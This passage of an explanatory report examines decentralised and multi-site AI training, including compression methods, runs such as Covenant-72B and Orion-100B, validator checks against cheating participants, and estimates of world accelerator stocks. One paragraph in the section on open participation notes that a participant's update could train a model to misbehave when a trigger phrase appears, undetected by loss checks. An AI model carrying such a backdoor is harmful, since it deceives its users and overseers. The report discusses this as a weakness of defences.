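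Quality also falls as more sites take part, because the copies drift apart in more directions before they are averaged. Epoch AI draws on experiments that Zachary Charles and colleagues published in 2025, and concludes that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run with 20 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute of a central run to reach the same quality, and one with 10,000 sites about six times. The estimate for 10,000 sites deserves little weight, because it extends a trend measured up to eight sites by a factor of more than a thousand.

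### Smaller messages

DiLoCo still sends a number for every weight. SparseLoCo, by Sarfi and colleagues, reduces the data sent by keeping only the largest weight changes and rounding them to 2 bits.

To avoid losing information, each site keeps the differences it didn't send, multiplies them by 0.95, and adds them to the next round's differences. This is called error feedback. Suppose a weight's difference is 0.01 in every round, which is too small to send. The stored amount grows to about 0.02 after two rounds and 0.08 after ten, and keeps growing until it is large enough to send. Small but persistent changes are therefore sent late, while changes that keep reversing mostly cancel out. The stored amounts have much the same effect as DiLoCo's momentum, so SparseLoCo drops the separate momentum term.

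The table compares methods on the same 512-million-parameter model. Total traffic is calculated from the size and number of exchanges. DeMo, a method from the company Nous Research, compresses its updates heavily but exchanges them at every step.

| Method | Sent per exchange | Exchanges | Total sent per site | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
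| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

The better SparseLoCo run sent about 1/900 as much data as ordinary training and came within 0.01 of its loss. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much data as SparseLoCo. Several members of the team work for Covenant AI, which trains models this way and has an interest in the result, but the test was fair in that the models, training data and number of training tokens were the same. The study is limited by the size of its models, the largest of which had 2 billion parameters.

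### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Two earlier runs tried these ideas on larger models and real internet connections, with participants the organisers had approved in advance. In one, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. It used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and sent the differences at 8 bits each. Up to 14 sites took part, with eight H100s each. The sites computed for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so the accelerators were busy 82% of the time.

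INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size. Epoch AI estimates that it would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has about a seventh of the parameters. But the two models were released around the same time and used similar amounts of training compute, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that training over the internet reduced performance only modestly. This is only one pair of models, and a coding model is not an ideal comparison for a general one.

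Nous Research trained the other model, Consilience, with DeMo. It has 40 billion parameters, and its first run covered 1.2 trillion tokens. That run used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet Consilience did worse on every test in the comparison below. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give on a test with four choices per question. DeMo also had the highest losses in the experiment by Sarfi and colleagues, but the gap was far too small to explain these scores, so something else in the data or training recipe probably contributed.

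### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind. Covenant AI trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. At 6 operations per parameter per token, the run took an estimated 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about a thousandth as much as the largest runs of 2025.

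The participants used SparseLoCo with 30 local steps per round. The program divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest differences in each block. Every one of them takes 14 bits, 2 for the rounded value and 12 for its position in the block (12 bits can number exactly 4,096 positions). The average is therefore

64 × 14 ÷ 4,096 = 0.22 bits per weight

An uncompressed difference takes 32 bits, so the messages shrink by a factor of 146. For 72 billion weights, each participant uploads about 2 gigabytes per round instead of 288. A more compact code could store each position in about 7.4 bits instead of 12, but Lidin and colleagues found that the extra processing wasn't worth it.

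Because participants also exchange updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. The same settings would cut the upload time in the DeepSeek-V3 example from thousands of years to about seven months at 60 Mbps.

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's accelerators were busy 82% of the time, training a model one-seventh the size.

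However, the reported 70 seconds doesn't fit the connection speeds given with it. Lidin and colleagues assume that each node stays within 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 Mbps takes 143 seconds. Each of the 20 participants then has to download the other 19 participants' updates, about 37 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mbps. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight accelerators, because the upload would then take 18 seconds and the download 75. Each participant would then need a connection of about 4 gigabits a second, which is common in data centers but rare in homes.

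With the slower connection, a round would take about 32 minutes instead of 21, and the whole run would take about 50% longer. A good home connection would therefore have been tolerable, but the hardware kept ordinary people out, because each participant needed at least eight B200s.

On average, 16.9 participants contributed to each round, or about 135 B200s if each had the minimum. Two of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks hold more than that. At this rate the run needed about 5,500 rounds, which take 81 days without interruptions. Renting 17 servers of eight B300s for that long, at Spheron's price of $54 an hour per server, would cost about $1.8 million. A single small data center could easily have trained the model, so Covenant-72B tests whether scattered sites can work together but doesn't yet show them doing something that such a data center couldn't.

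### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues tested six models in the same way, without giving them worked examples. The table leaves out the smallest, Llama-2-7B. LLM360 trained K2, an open model, in a conventional cluster, as Meta did with Llama 2. The compute figures use the same rule of 6 operations per parameter per token.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama-2-70B |
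|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where training took place | Internet | Internet | Internet | One cluster | One cluster |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (10^23 FLOP) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science, hard) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
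| ARC-Easy (school science, easy) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

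Covenant-72B scores far higher than the two earlier internet runs and about the same as K2. It used a little over half as much compute as Llama-2-70B, which it beats on two of the seven tests and trails on the other five.

These results are limited evidence of how much quality is lost by training over the internet. Covenant AI used DCLM, a collection of web text that came out a year after Llama 2, and better data could hide a loss from the method. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and recipes. Settling the question would require training the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in one cluster, which would roughly double the cost of the project. The small controlled experiments with SparseLoCo suggest that the loss is slight, and the scores at 72 billion parameters are compatible with that.

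The comparison models are also old; Llama 2 dates from July 2023. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B scored 40.9 on MMLU-Pro, while Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter chat model of 2024 scored 70 in Epoch AI's list. The tests may have differed in their details, but such differences are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. Covenant-72B follows the design of Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 14 times as much text. Covenant-72B also trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, which later training extended to 8,192, while agents like those discussed earlier work with hundreds of thousands.

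So there is little reason to choose Covenant-72B over a downloadable model from 2026. But its shortcomings look like those of any model trained on so little text, and with more participants or a longer run, the project could have trained it on more.

### Strangers in the training run

In a run that anyone can join, a participant might send random numbers, copy someone else's update to collect a reward, or try to sabotage the model. Covenant AI dealt with this through a program called Gauntlet, which rewards useful work through the Bittensor blockchain. A validator, a computer that judges the submissions, does the following in each round:

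1. It runs quick checks on every submission, for instance that the participant is working from the current version of the model.
2. For some of the participants, it measures the model's loss on a small sample of text before and after applying the update. A useful update lowers the loss.
3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An honest participant should have improved the model more on its own assignment. If the opposite is true, the score is negative, since the update may be a copy.
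4. It combines these results with the participant's record from earlier rounds and selects up to 20 updates.

The software also scales the updates to a typical size before averaging them, so that no participant can dominate the result with very large values. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update and 16.9 had theirs included in the model. The surplus was deliberate, so that another participant could immediately replace one who left.

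At least 70 different IDs contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change hands. But one owner can hold several IDs, so the number of independent people or companies could be smaller.

These checks are better at catching lazy participants than malicious ones. An update that lowers the loss on ordinary text could in principle also train the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and a test on ordinary text wouldn't reveal this. The paper doesn't report any such attack.

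The run with open participation also had a central organiser, Covenant AI, which chose the design and the data and intervened during training. When fewer participants joined than planned, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the size of the outer update from 1 to 0.65. In the terms Kryś and colleagues use, the run had decentralised machines and a coordinating body.

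The run was also vulnerable because participants exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare, and downloaded the training text from online storage. A government could have tried to stop the run by giving orders to Cloudflare or Covenant AI. The participants could presumably have switched to another storage company, and because Covenant AI published intermediate versions of the model, anyone with enough hardware could have continued from the latest one. An order would probably have delayed the run rather than ended it, but only if somebody else was able and willing to take over.

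### Runs between professional sites

Large companies study the same methods for different reasons. They own plenty of accelerators, but a single site can run out of electricity, cooling or space, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains. Chips also fail constantly in a very large cluster.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Keith Rush and colleagues at Google, addresses the failures. In DiLoCo, all sites have to finish a round before any of them can continue, so one broken or slow site holds up the rest. The new version removes the waiting:

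- Google divides the accelerators into groups called learners. Each learner holds the whole model and trains without pausing.
- A central program, the syncer, keeps the shared weights. It runs on ordinary processors, because averaging takes little computation.
- The program splits the weights into 24 fragments. At each step it collects one fragment from the learners, updates it and sends it back while training goes on.
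- The syncer can proceed with a single learner's fragment. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for others (the "grace window").
- Learners that have processed more text since the last update count for more in the average.

The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary training, even with software that reorganises the cluster around a broken chip, would spend only 58% of its capacity on useful work. Training with eight learners would spend 88%, because a failure interrupts only an eighth of the system. A 5-billion-parameter model that Google trained under these simulated conditions did about as well as one trained the ordinary way. It averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the other model.

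In another test, Google mixed two generations of its TPUs, the slower of which lagged by up to 18%. A version that waited for all eight learners used 84% of the capacity. The version with the grace window used all of it and produced an equally good model. When the syncer neither waited for all eight nor used a grace window, the model's score on images fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the syncer was mostly updating the shared weights from one learner at a time.

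Google also added learners partway through a run, as if borrowing chips that were idle at night. Quadrupling the number of learners for half of the work cut the training time to 62%, almost exactly the 62.5% expected if adding them caused no slowdown (half the time, plus a quarter of the other half).

All of this would help volunteers, whose computers are mismatched, come and go, and fail much more often than once a year. A run on 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year is interrupted about as often as one on 3,300 home computers that each drop out once a day. But the experiments used on the order of a thousand real chips, all under Google's control, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that holds at the frontier, the penalty that Epoch AI derived from smaller models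 is too high.

A company can also pay for a connection so fast that it needs none of these methods. In July 2026 the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two clusters of H200s, 52 miles apart, with links carrying 111.2 terabits a second, nearly two million times the 60 Mbps of a home upload. By Epoch AI's formula, the exchanges that would take 5,000 years over home connections would take about 25 hours in total. DriveNets, which is selling the technology, says the two sites work as a single cluster, and the capacity is clearly enough for ordinary data parallelism. Google is building a network called Virgo for work too large for one data center, according to Tom's Hardware.

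Training across professional sites makes a model less dependent on any one building, power supply or local authority. Such runs are distributed but not decentralised, because one company controls every site and an order to that company applies to them all. If the sites were in several countries, a government could still act against the company's headquarters or cut off the site on its own territory, though with Decoupled DiLoCo the remaining sites would continue training.

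### The smallest possible site

In every run described here, each site has to hold the whole model, and a model takes up much more memory during training than when it is finished. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for every weight. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimizer (the program that sets the size of each adjustment) keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. A finished model stored at 4.25 bits per weight needs about a thirtieth as much memory.

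At 16 bytes per weight, Covenant-72B needs 1,152 GB, which is why each participant needed eight B200s, with 1,536 GB between them. Even so, Covenant AI's software had to move SparseLoCo's stored differences out of the accelerators' memory during the local steps.

| Model | Memory to run one copy at 4.25 bits | Memory to train one copy | Fewest B300s to train one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 1 GB | 32 GB | 1 |
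| Covenant-72B | 38 GB | 1.2 TB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 356 GB | 10.7 TB | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 TB | 44 TB | 155 |

Developers can lower these numbers by storing the running averages in fewer bits or keeping them in ordinary memory, though this somewhat reduces speed or quality. They also need memory for intermediate results, which the table doesn't include.

For a model of K3's size, each participant would need about 20 servers with eight B300s each. Many companies and universities could provide that, and they could be on different continents with fairly ordinary connections between them. A person with one 32 GB gaming GPU could help train a model of at most 2 billion parameters. To help train a larger one, people with such machines would have to divide the model among themselves.

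## Training runs that divide the model or the work among sites

If the participants split a model by layers, each machine trains only the layers it holds. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet. Training that layer takes about 14 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, so a gaming GPU with 32 GB could hold one or two layers. Between 40 and 80 such GPUs could hold the whole model, whereas each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed over 1,100 GB.

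The largest models have layers too big for this. One layer of Kimi K3 has about 30 billion weights and needs roughly 480 GB to train, so owners of gaming PCs would have to divide the layer's experts among themselves as well. Epoch AI mentions two research projects that split experts this way, Learning@home and SPES.

A divided model produces traffic at every training step:

1. For each token, a machine passes the next one a list of numbers as long as the model's width, just as in inference.
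2. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text and computes the error.
3. Lists of the same length travel back along the chain. They contain the gradient of the error with respect to each machine's output, which the machine needs to adjust its own weights.

Long distances do less harm here than in inference, because the training text already exists and the machines can work on many passages at once. In a simple pipeline with a fast enough network, each machine is idle for this share of the time:

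idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (passages per step + stages − 1)

With 16 stages, the machines are idle 79% of the time if they process four passages per step, and 19% if they process 64.

The amount of data is the bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes per number, every machine in the middle of a single chain would have to upload about 420 million GB over the whole run, which would take 1,800 years at 60 Mbps. Parallel chains can share this load, since each processes different text. With a hundred chains, and with the lists of numbers sent between machines a hundredth as long, the uploads would take about two months. The chains would also have to average their weights occasionally, as in DiLoCo, but each machine would exchange only the weights of its own layers.

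### Wider models and slow connections

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, pointed out that this traffic grows more slowly than the computation. If a model's width doubles, each token's list becomes twice as long, but a layer has about four times as many weights and needs about four times as much arithmetic. The machines therefore spend more of their time computing and less waiting for data. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the "square-cube law" because, if the amount of text per step also grows in proportion to the width, traffic grows with the square of the width and computation with the cube.

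They tested it on Nvidia V100s, each holding one layer, with 500 Mbps connections. The table shows the share of time the GPUs were busy.

| Size of the layers | Width | Busy, no added delay | Busy, 100-millisecond round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| "xxlarge" | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |

Since then, the law has helped less than expected from these numbers. Developers now enlarge models mainly by adding experts, which increases the total number of weights but not the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek-V3 has almost four times as many parameters as GPT-3 but is much narrower. Accelerators are also now many times faster than the V100, so they finish their layers sooner and wait longer for data over the same connection.

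SWARM also handles machines that disappear. Several machines hold each stage, and the software sends each batch to one that is free, giving faster machines more work. If a stage loses too many machines, machines from other stages switch to it and download its weights. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real departures, the system without switching had fallen to 45% of the best possible speed by the last hour. When the system checked every five minutes whether machines should switch, it still ran at 89%.

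For about four weeks, the team trained a language model on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could take back at any time. The model learned about as well as one the team trained conventionally on 128 A100s, but it had only 1 billion distinct weights because groups of 16 layers shared the same ones. In a separate speed test with ordinary layers, the 400 GPUs reached only 46% of the speed they would have had with a perfect network.

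### Compressing the intermediate results

Sites that each hold the whole model can compress their updates heavily because the errors partly cancel when the updates are averaged. In a pipeline, each machine computes with the distorted output of the one before it, so the errors carry forward. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Subspace Networks* that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

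Their method, which their company Pluralis first called Protocol Models, relies on each layer adding its output to the list it receives. When the list passes from one machine to the next, it is therefore the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. The training program allows the layers to add only certain patterns.

Suppose a list has four numbers, and each layer may add only multiples of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The sum of these additions has the form (a, a, b, −b), however many layers there are. If the sum is (3, 3, 5, −5), the machine sends 3 and 5, and the next machine rebuilds the sum exactly. The starting lists don't have this form, but every machine keeps a fixed table of them and can add the right one if it knows the token.

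In the experiments, the lists had 4,096 numbers and the layers could use 40 patterns, which made the messages about 100 times smaller. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 64 of Nvidia's L4 GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia, over connections as slow as 60 Mbps. The run was as fast as one within a single cloud region, and the same run without compression was 13 times slower.

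They report no loss of quality, but an outside test found a large one. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, trained models on equal amounts of text with Pluralis's method and with their own, MAPL, which lets each boundary learn its own patterns. These are their results for models of 1 billion parameters in four stages:

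| Method | Compression | Loss | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.68 | 44.1 |
| Pluralis's method, Muon optimizer | 8 times | 3.05 | 37.6 |
| Pluralis's method, AdamW optimizer | 8 times | 3.38 | 35.3 |
| MAPL | 8 times | 2.72 | 43.3 |
| MAPL with further rounding | 16 times | 2.76 | 32.4 |

The last row shows that the loss alone can be a misleading measure of compression. The loss barely rose, but random guessing would score about 31 on these tests.

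The optimizer probably explains part of the disagreement. Ramasinghe and colleagues compared their models with uncompressed ones trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer whose models naturally use few patterns, while Janson and colleagues trained their uncompressed models with Muon, a newer optimizer that usually learns faster. A compressed model can match the AdamW version and still perform well below what the same computing power could have produced. Janson and colleagues are promoting a competing method, though they compared all the methods on the same text.

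The evidence for ResBM, from the company Macrocosmos, has the same weakness. ResBM places a small network at the end of each stage to shorten the list of numbers it sends and another at the start of the next stage to expand it. Both are trained with the rest of the model. A few of the numbers also pass straight through, which keeps training stable. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with lists 128 times shorter. Its perplexity was 21.77, compared with 21.75 for the uncompressed model. But they trained the compressed model with Muon and the uncompressed one with AdamW, and their own experiments show that Muon trains uncompressed models faster. Compression may therefore have hurt the model more than the scores show.

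The gain in speed is more certain. Over simulated 80 Mbps links, eight GPUs processed 609 tokens a second without compression and 6,795 with ResBM and Muon. The uncompressed model reached 7,530 tokens a second over 10 Gbps links.

### Orion-100B

In June 2026 Macrocosmos reported using ResBM to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, the company's own report, calls it the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet to the company's knowledge. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, on ordinary text.) The run worked as follows:

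- Macrocosmos divided the model's 90 layers into 16 stages, each on a single A100 with 80 GB of memory. There were three copies of every stage, so the run used 48 A100s.
- The company rented the A100s from several providers in five US data centers. Their median connection carried 856 Mbps up and 1,322 Mbps down.
- ResBM made the lists 64 times shorter, which cut each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. At the median upload speed, that takes 0.02 seconds instead of 1.3.
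- As in SWARM, the software chose a route through the available machines for each batch.
- After about ten steps, the three copies of each stage averaged their weights. Training phases lasted 100 minutes on average and the averaging 22.

While training, the A100s ran at an average of 30.8% of their rated arithmetic speed. Cruz estimates that this is about 65% of the speed the same hardware would reach in one place, rising to 82% in the best six hours. These percentages exclude the pauses for averaging, which took up 18% of the time. With the pauses included, Orion ran at about 53% of the speed of a central cluster that had none. Cruz expects averaging after every 100 steps to nearly eliminate the pauses without hurting the model, but this wasn't tested in Orion.

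The report's figure of about 9,000 tokens a second also looks too high for an average. At 6 operations per parameter per token, 30.8% of the A100s' rated speed is 7,700 tokens a second. That is closer to the run's overall rate, including pauses, of about 6,400 a second (1.1 billion tokens in about two days).

Orion is the largest of these runs by parameter count, but not by compute. It took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Covenant-72B's total and about a millionth of the largest runs of 2025. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion for a model of this size, which would take ten years at Orion's pace. The report gives no benchmark scores, which would mean little for a model trained on so little text. Cruz fairly calls the run a "system-viability proof". If the company's measurements are right, it is good evidence that single accelerators on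 data-center internet lines can together train a model too large for any one of them to hold.

Macrocosmos says it stopped the run for cost reasons. At Cruz's lowest price of $1.25 an hour per A100, renting the hardware for two days cost under $3,000, while training on 2 trillion tokens would cost about $5 million. The report also argues that the approach is cheap, because 16 A100s cost $20 an hour and the eight B200s that a Covenant-72B participant needed cost about $50. But a B200 has about seven times an A100's rated speed, so the B200s do over 40% more arithmetic per dollar. Orion's advantage is instead that someone can contribute a single A100.

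Nobody outside the company contributed hardware to this run. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, it was distributed but not decentralised, and Macrocosmos could end it at any moment, which it did. The company plans to add mixed hardware, machines that providers can take back, machines run by strangers and finally home computers. In June 2025 it opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone, and the system failed almost immediately from overload and attacks. The team spent most of the following year on models of 1.5 billion parameters.

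### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse because most of the work is inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Scattered machines can generate attempts without exchanging data with each other. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, comparing them doesn't show how to adjust the weights, so the trainer may discard them and the machines have to generate more.

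*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect used this method to further train QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Anyone could contribute a machine to write attempts, while trusted central machines did the training. According to Epoch AI, over 800 nodes took part, and the machines writing attempts used four times as much computing power as the central machines.

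A contributor needs 64 GB to hold the model at 16 bits per weight, compared with about 512 GB to train it. Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer GPUs are enough, although it would take at least three 32 GB cards to leave room for the KV cache. The contributor sends back only text and some data for checking, but must download far more because the weights change at every step. Downloading 64 GB takes 17 minutes at 500 Mbps. INTELLECT-2 let contributors keep working during the download by using weights a few steps old.

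Contributors could cheat to collect rewards with less work, for instance by running a smaller model. Prime Intellect had several defences:

- The contributor's software records a fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted machine recomputes the results and compares them. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the attempt, because it can process the whole text at once.
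- The software assigns the problems by a fixed rule, so contributors can't pick easy ones.
- An attempt must reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave the end marker a probability of more than 10%, so contributors can't cut answers short.

This checking is more reliable than the checks on updates in the Covenant-72B run, because the results can be compared with a correct computation. It covers only the contributors' work. Prime Intellect's machines did all the training and its relay servers handed out the weights, so an order to the company could have stopped the run. But every contributor had a recent copy of the whole model, and anyone with enough hardware to train it could have continued.

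Jaghouar and colleagues say that the resulting model improved on QwQ-32B, which was already good at reasoning. The run therefore shows that scattered machines can refine a capable model, but not that they can train one from scratch.

In December 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised run of this kind. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the new model beat Z.ai's own version of GLM-4.5 Air, the model it started from, on every test, but this is evidence about the training method, not about dispersal.

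Companies also spread reinforcement learning over their own sites. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on software for such training, cites the coding company Cursor, whose production training spanned three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors. The paper finds that only 1% to 3% of the weights change at each step, so the trainer can send just the changes. For a model like INTELLECT-2, the changed values would total 0.6 to 1.9 GB, compared with 64 GB for all the weights, plus some data to mark their positions. Contributors could download the values in 10 to 31 seconds at 500 Mbps, and even a slow home connection would be enough.

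### Home computers

Pretraining runs on home computers have stayed much smaller. Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network, according to Epoch AI. Macrocosmos runs a public demonstration called Train at Home on the same technology as Orion, but Cruz says it needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed.

BlockTrain, the system from Toth and Oprisa that writes whole passages at once, avoids sending intermediate results during training. In an ordinary model, how an early layer is adjusted depends on all the later ones, so the machines have to exchange data at every step. BlockTrain gives each block of layers its own task. The block learns to predict the right answer from the preceding text and a noisy version of that answer, with more noise for some blocks than for others. A machine can therefore train its block alone and only occasionally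 send an update for averaging. To write text, the model starts from pure noise and passes it through the blocks in turn.

On Wikipedia text read byte by byte, BlockTrain reached a perplexity of 3.89, close to the figure of about 3.74 for an ordinary model. However, the BlockTrain model was tiny and was trained on one GPU. Training with three hosts over the public internet also improved the model in a test, but perplexity ended at about 6.1.

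Quality fell when the blocks got smaller, which is a disadvantage for machines that can hold only small blocks. In short runs with 12 layers in total, three blocks of four layers reached a perplexity of 9.0, while twelve blocks of one layer reached 15.3 (lower is better). In a simulation of late updates, the model learned as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived in time, but clearly worse when only 61% did.

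The claimed memory saving also needs caution. Toth and Oprisa say that a worker's optimizer needs 0.2 GB, instead of 100 GB for the full model. The model they trained had three blocks, which would need 0.6 GB in total, so the 100 GB presumably refers to a much larger model.

### The trillion-parameter plan

Covenant-72B came from Subnet 3, one part of the Bittensor network. In April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor and accused one of its co-founders of controlling the network centrally, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*. Other participants restarted the subnet from its published code, and its new organisers announced a trillion-parameter training run for the second half of May. BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain developers, so it isn't a neutral source. If its account is right, the subnet outlasted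 the loss of its central organiser.

The plan was extremely ambitious. If every participant had to hold the whole model, as in the Covenant-72B run, each would need about 16 TB of memory, or at least 56 B300s. Even with no more text than Covenant-72B used, training would take 14 times as much computation, or about three years at that run's pace. More participants could shorten this, and a mixture of experts would need less computation but no less memory.

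It is not clear whether the run ever started. The BlockEden.xyz article dates from April. The trillion-parameter run had probably not succeeded by June, when Macrocosmos still described its own 100-billion-parameter model as the largest. Macrocosmos also works on Bittensor and would probably have known about a successful run there.

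## Counts of where the accelerators are

The Covenant-72B run used about 135 accelerators at a time, and Orion-100B used 48. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the world total at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data center, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had about 300,000, or less than 2% of the total.

By the middle of 2026 the stock had about doubled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and its figures imply about 12 million by mid-2025. Over the next twelve months, the computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch estimates reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million by June 2026.

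### Estimating sales from revenue

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works mostly from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, which was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025.
2. Divide it among the chip models, using what Nvidia has told investors about each one.
3. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated price, for example about $25,600 for an H100 or H200 in 2025.
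4. Multiply the number of chips by the model's speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. One of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, counts as 2.3.

Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200 and B300), not counting China. Epoch's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is 2% below Nvidia's, but its Blackwell count is 15% below. Because each Blackwell does more arithmetic than an older chip, Epoch's shortfall in total computing power is larger than 2%.

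The other companies' chips are harder to count. Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, its chip supplier, and what a TPU costs. Epoch's estimates for Amazon are the least certain. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The totals include retired chips and chips not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably 12 to 16 million were running.

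The unit is also a poor guide to how many people the chips can serve. Epoch has a second index, which estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once if each has a history of 262,000 tokens in the cache. Capacity grew 4.6-fold by this index in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold by the original unit. The index also accounts for memory and the links between chips, so one GB300 counts as eight H200s. This index is a calculation too, and when Epoch checked it with Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the predicted output.

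### The largest sites

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the power each chip's server draws. Otherwise it estimates the power from the cooling equipment visible from above, a less reliable method. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

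The first five rows below come from Epoch AI's database of sites, and the last from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column divides computing power by electrical power.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
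| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

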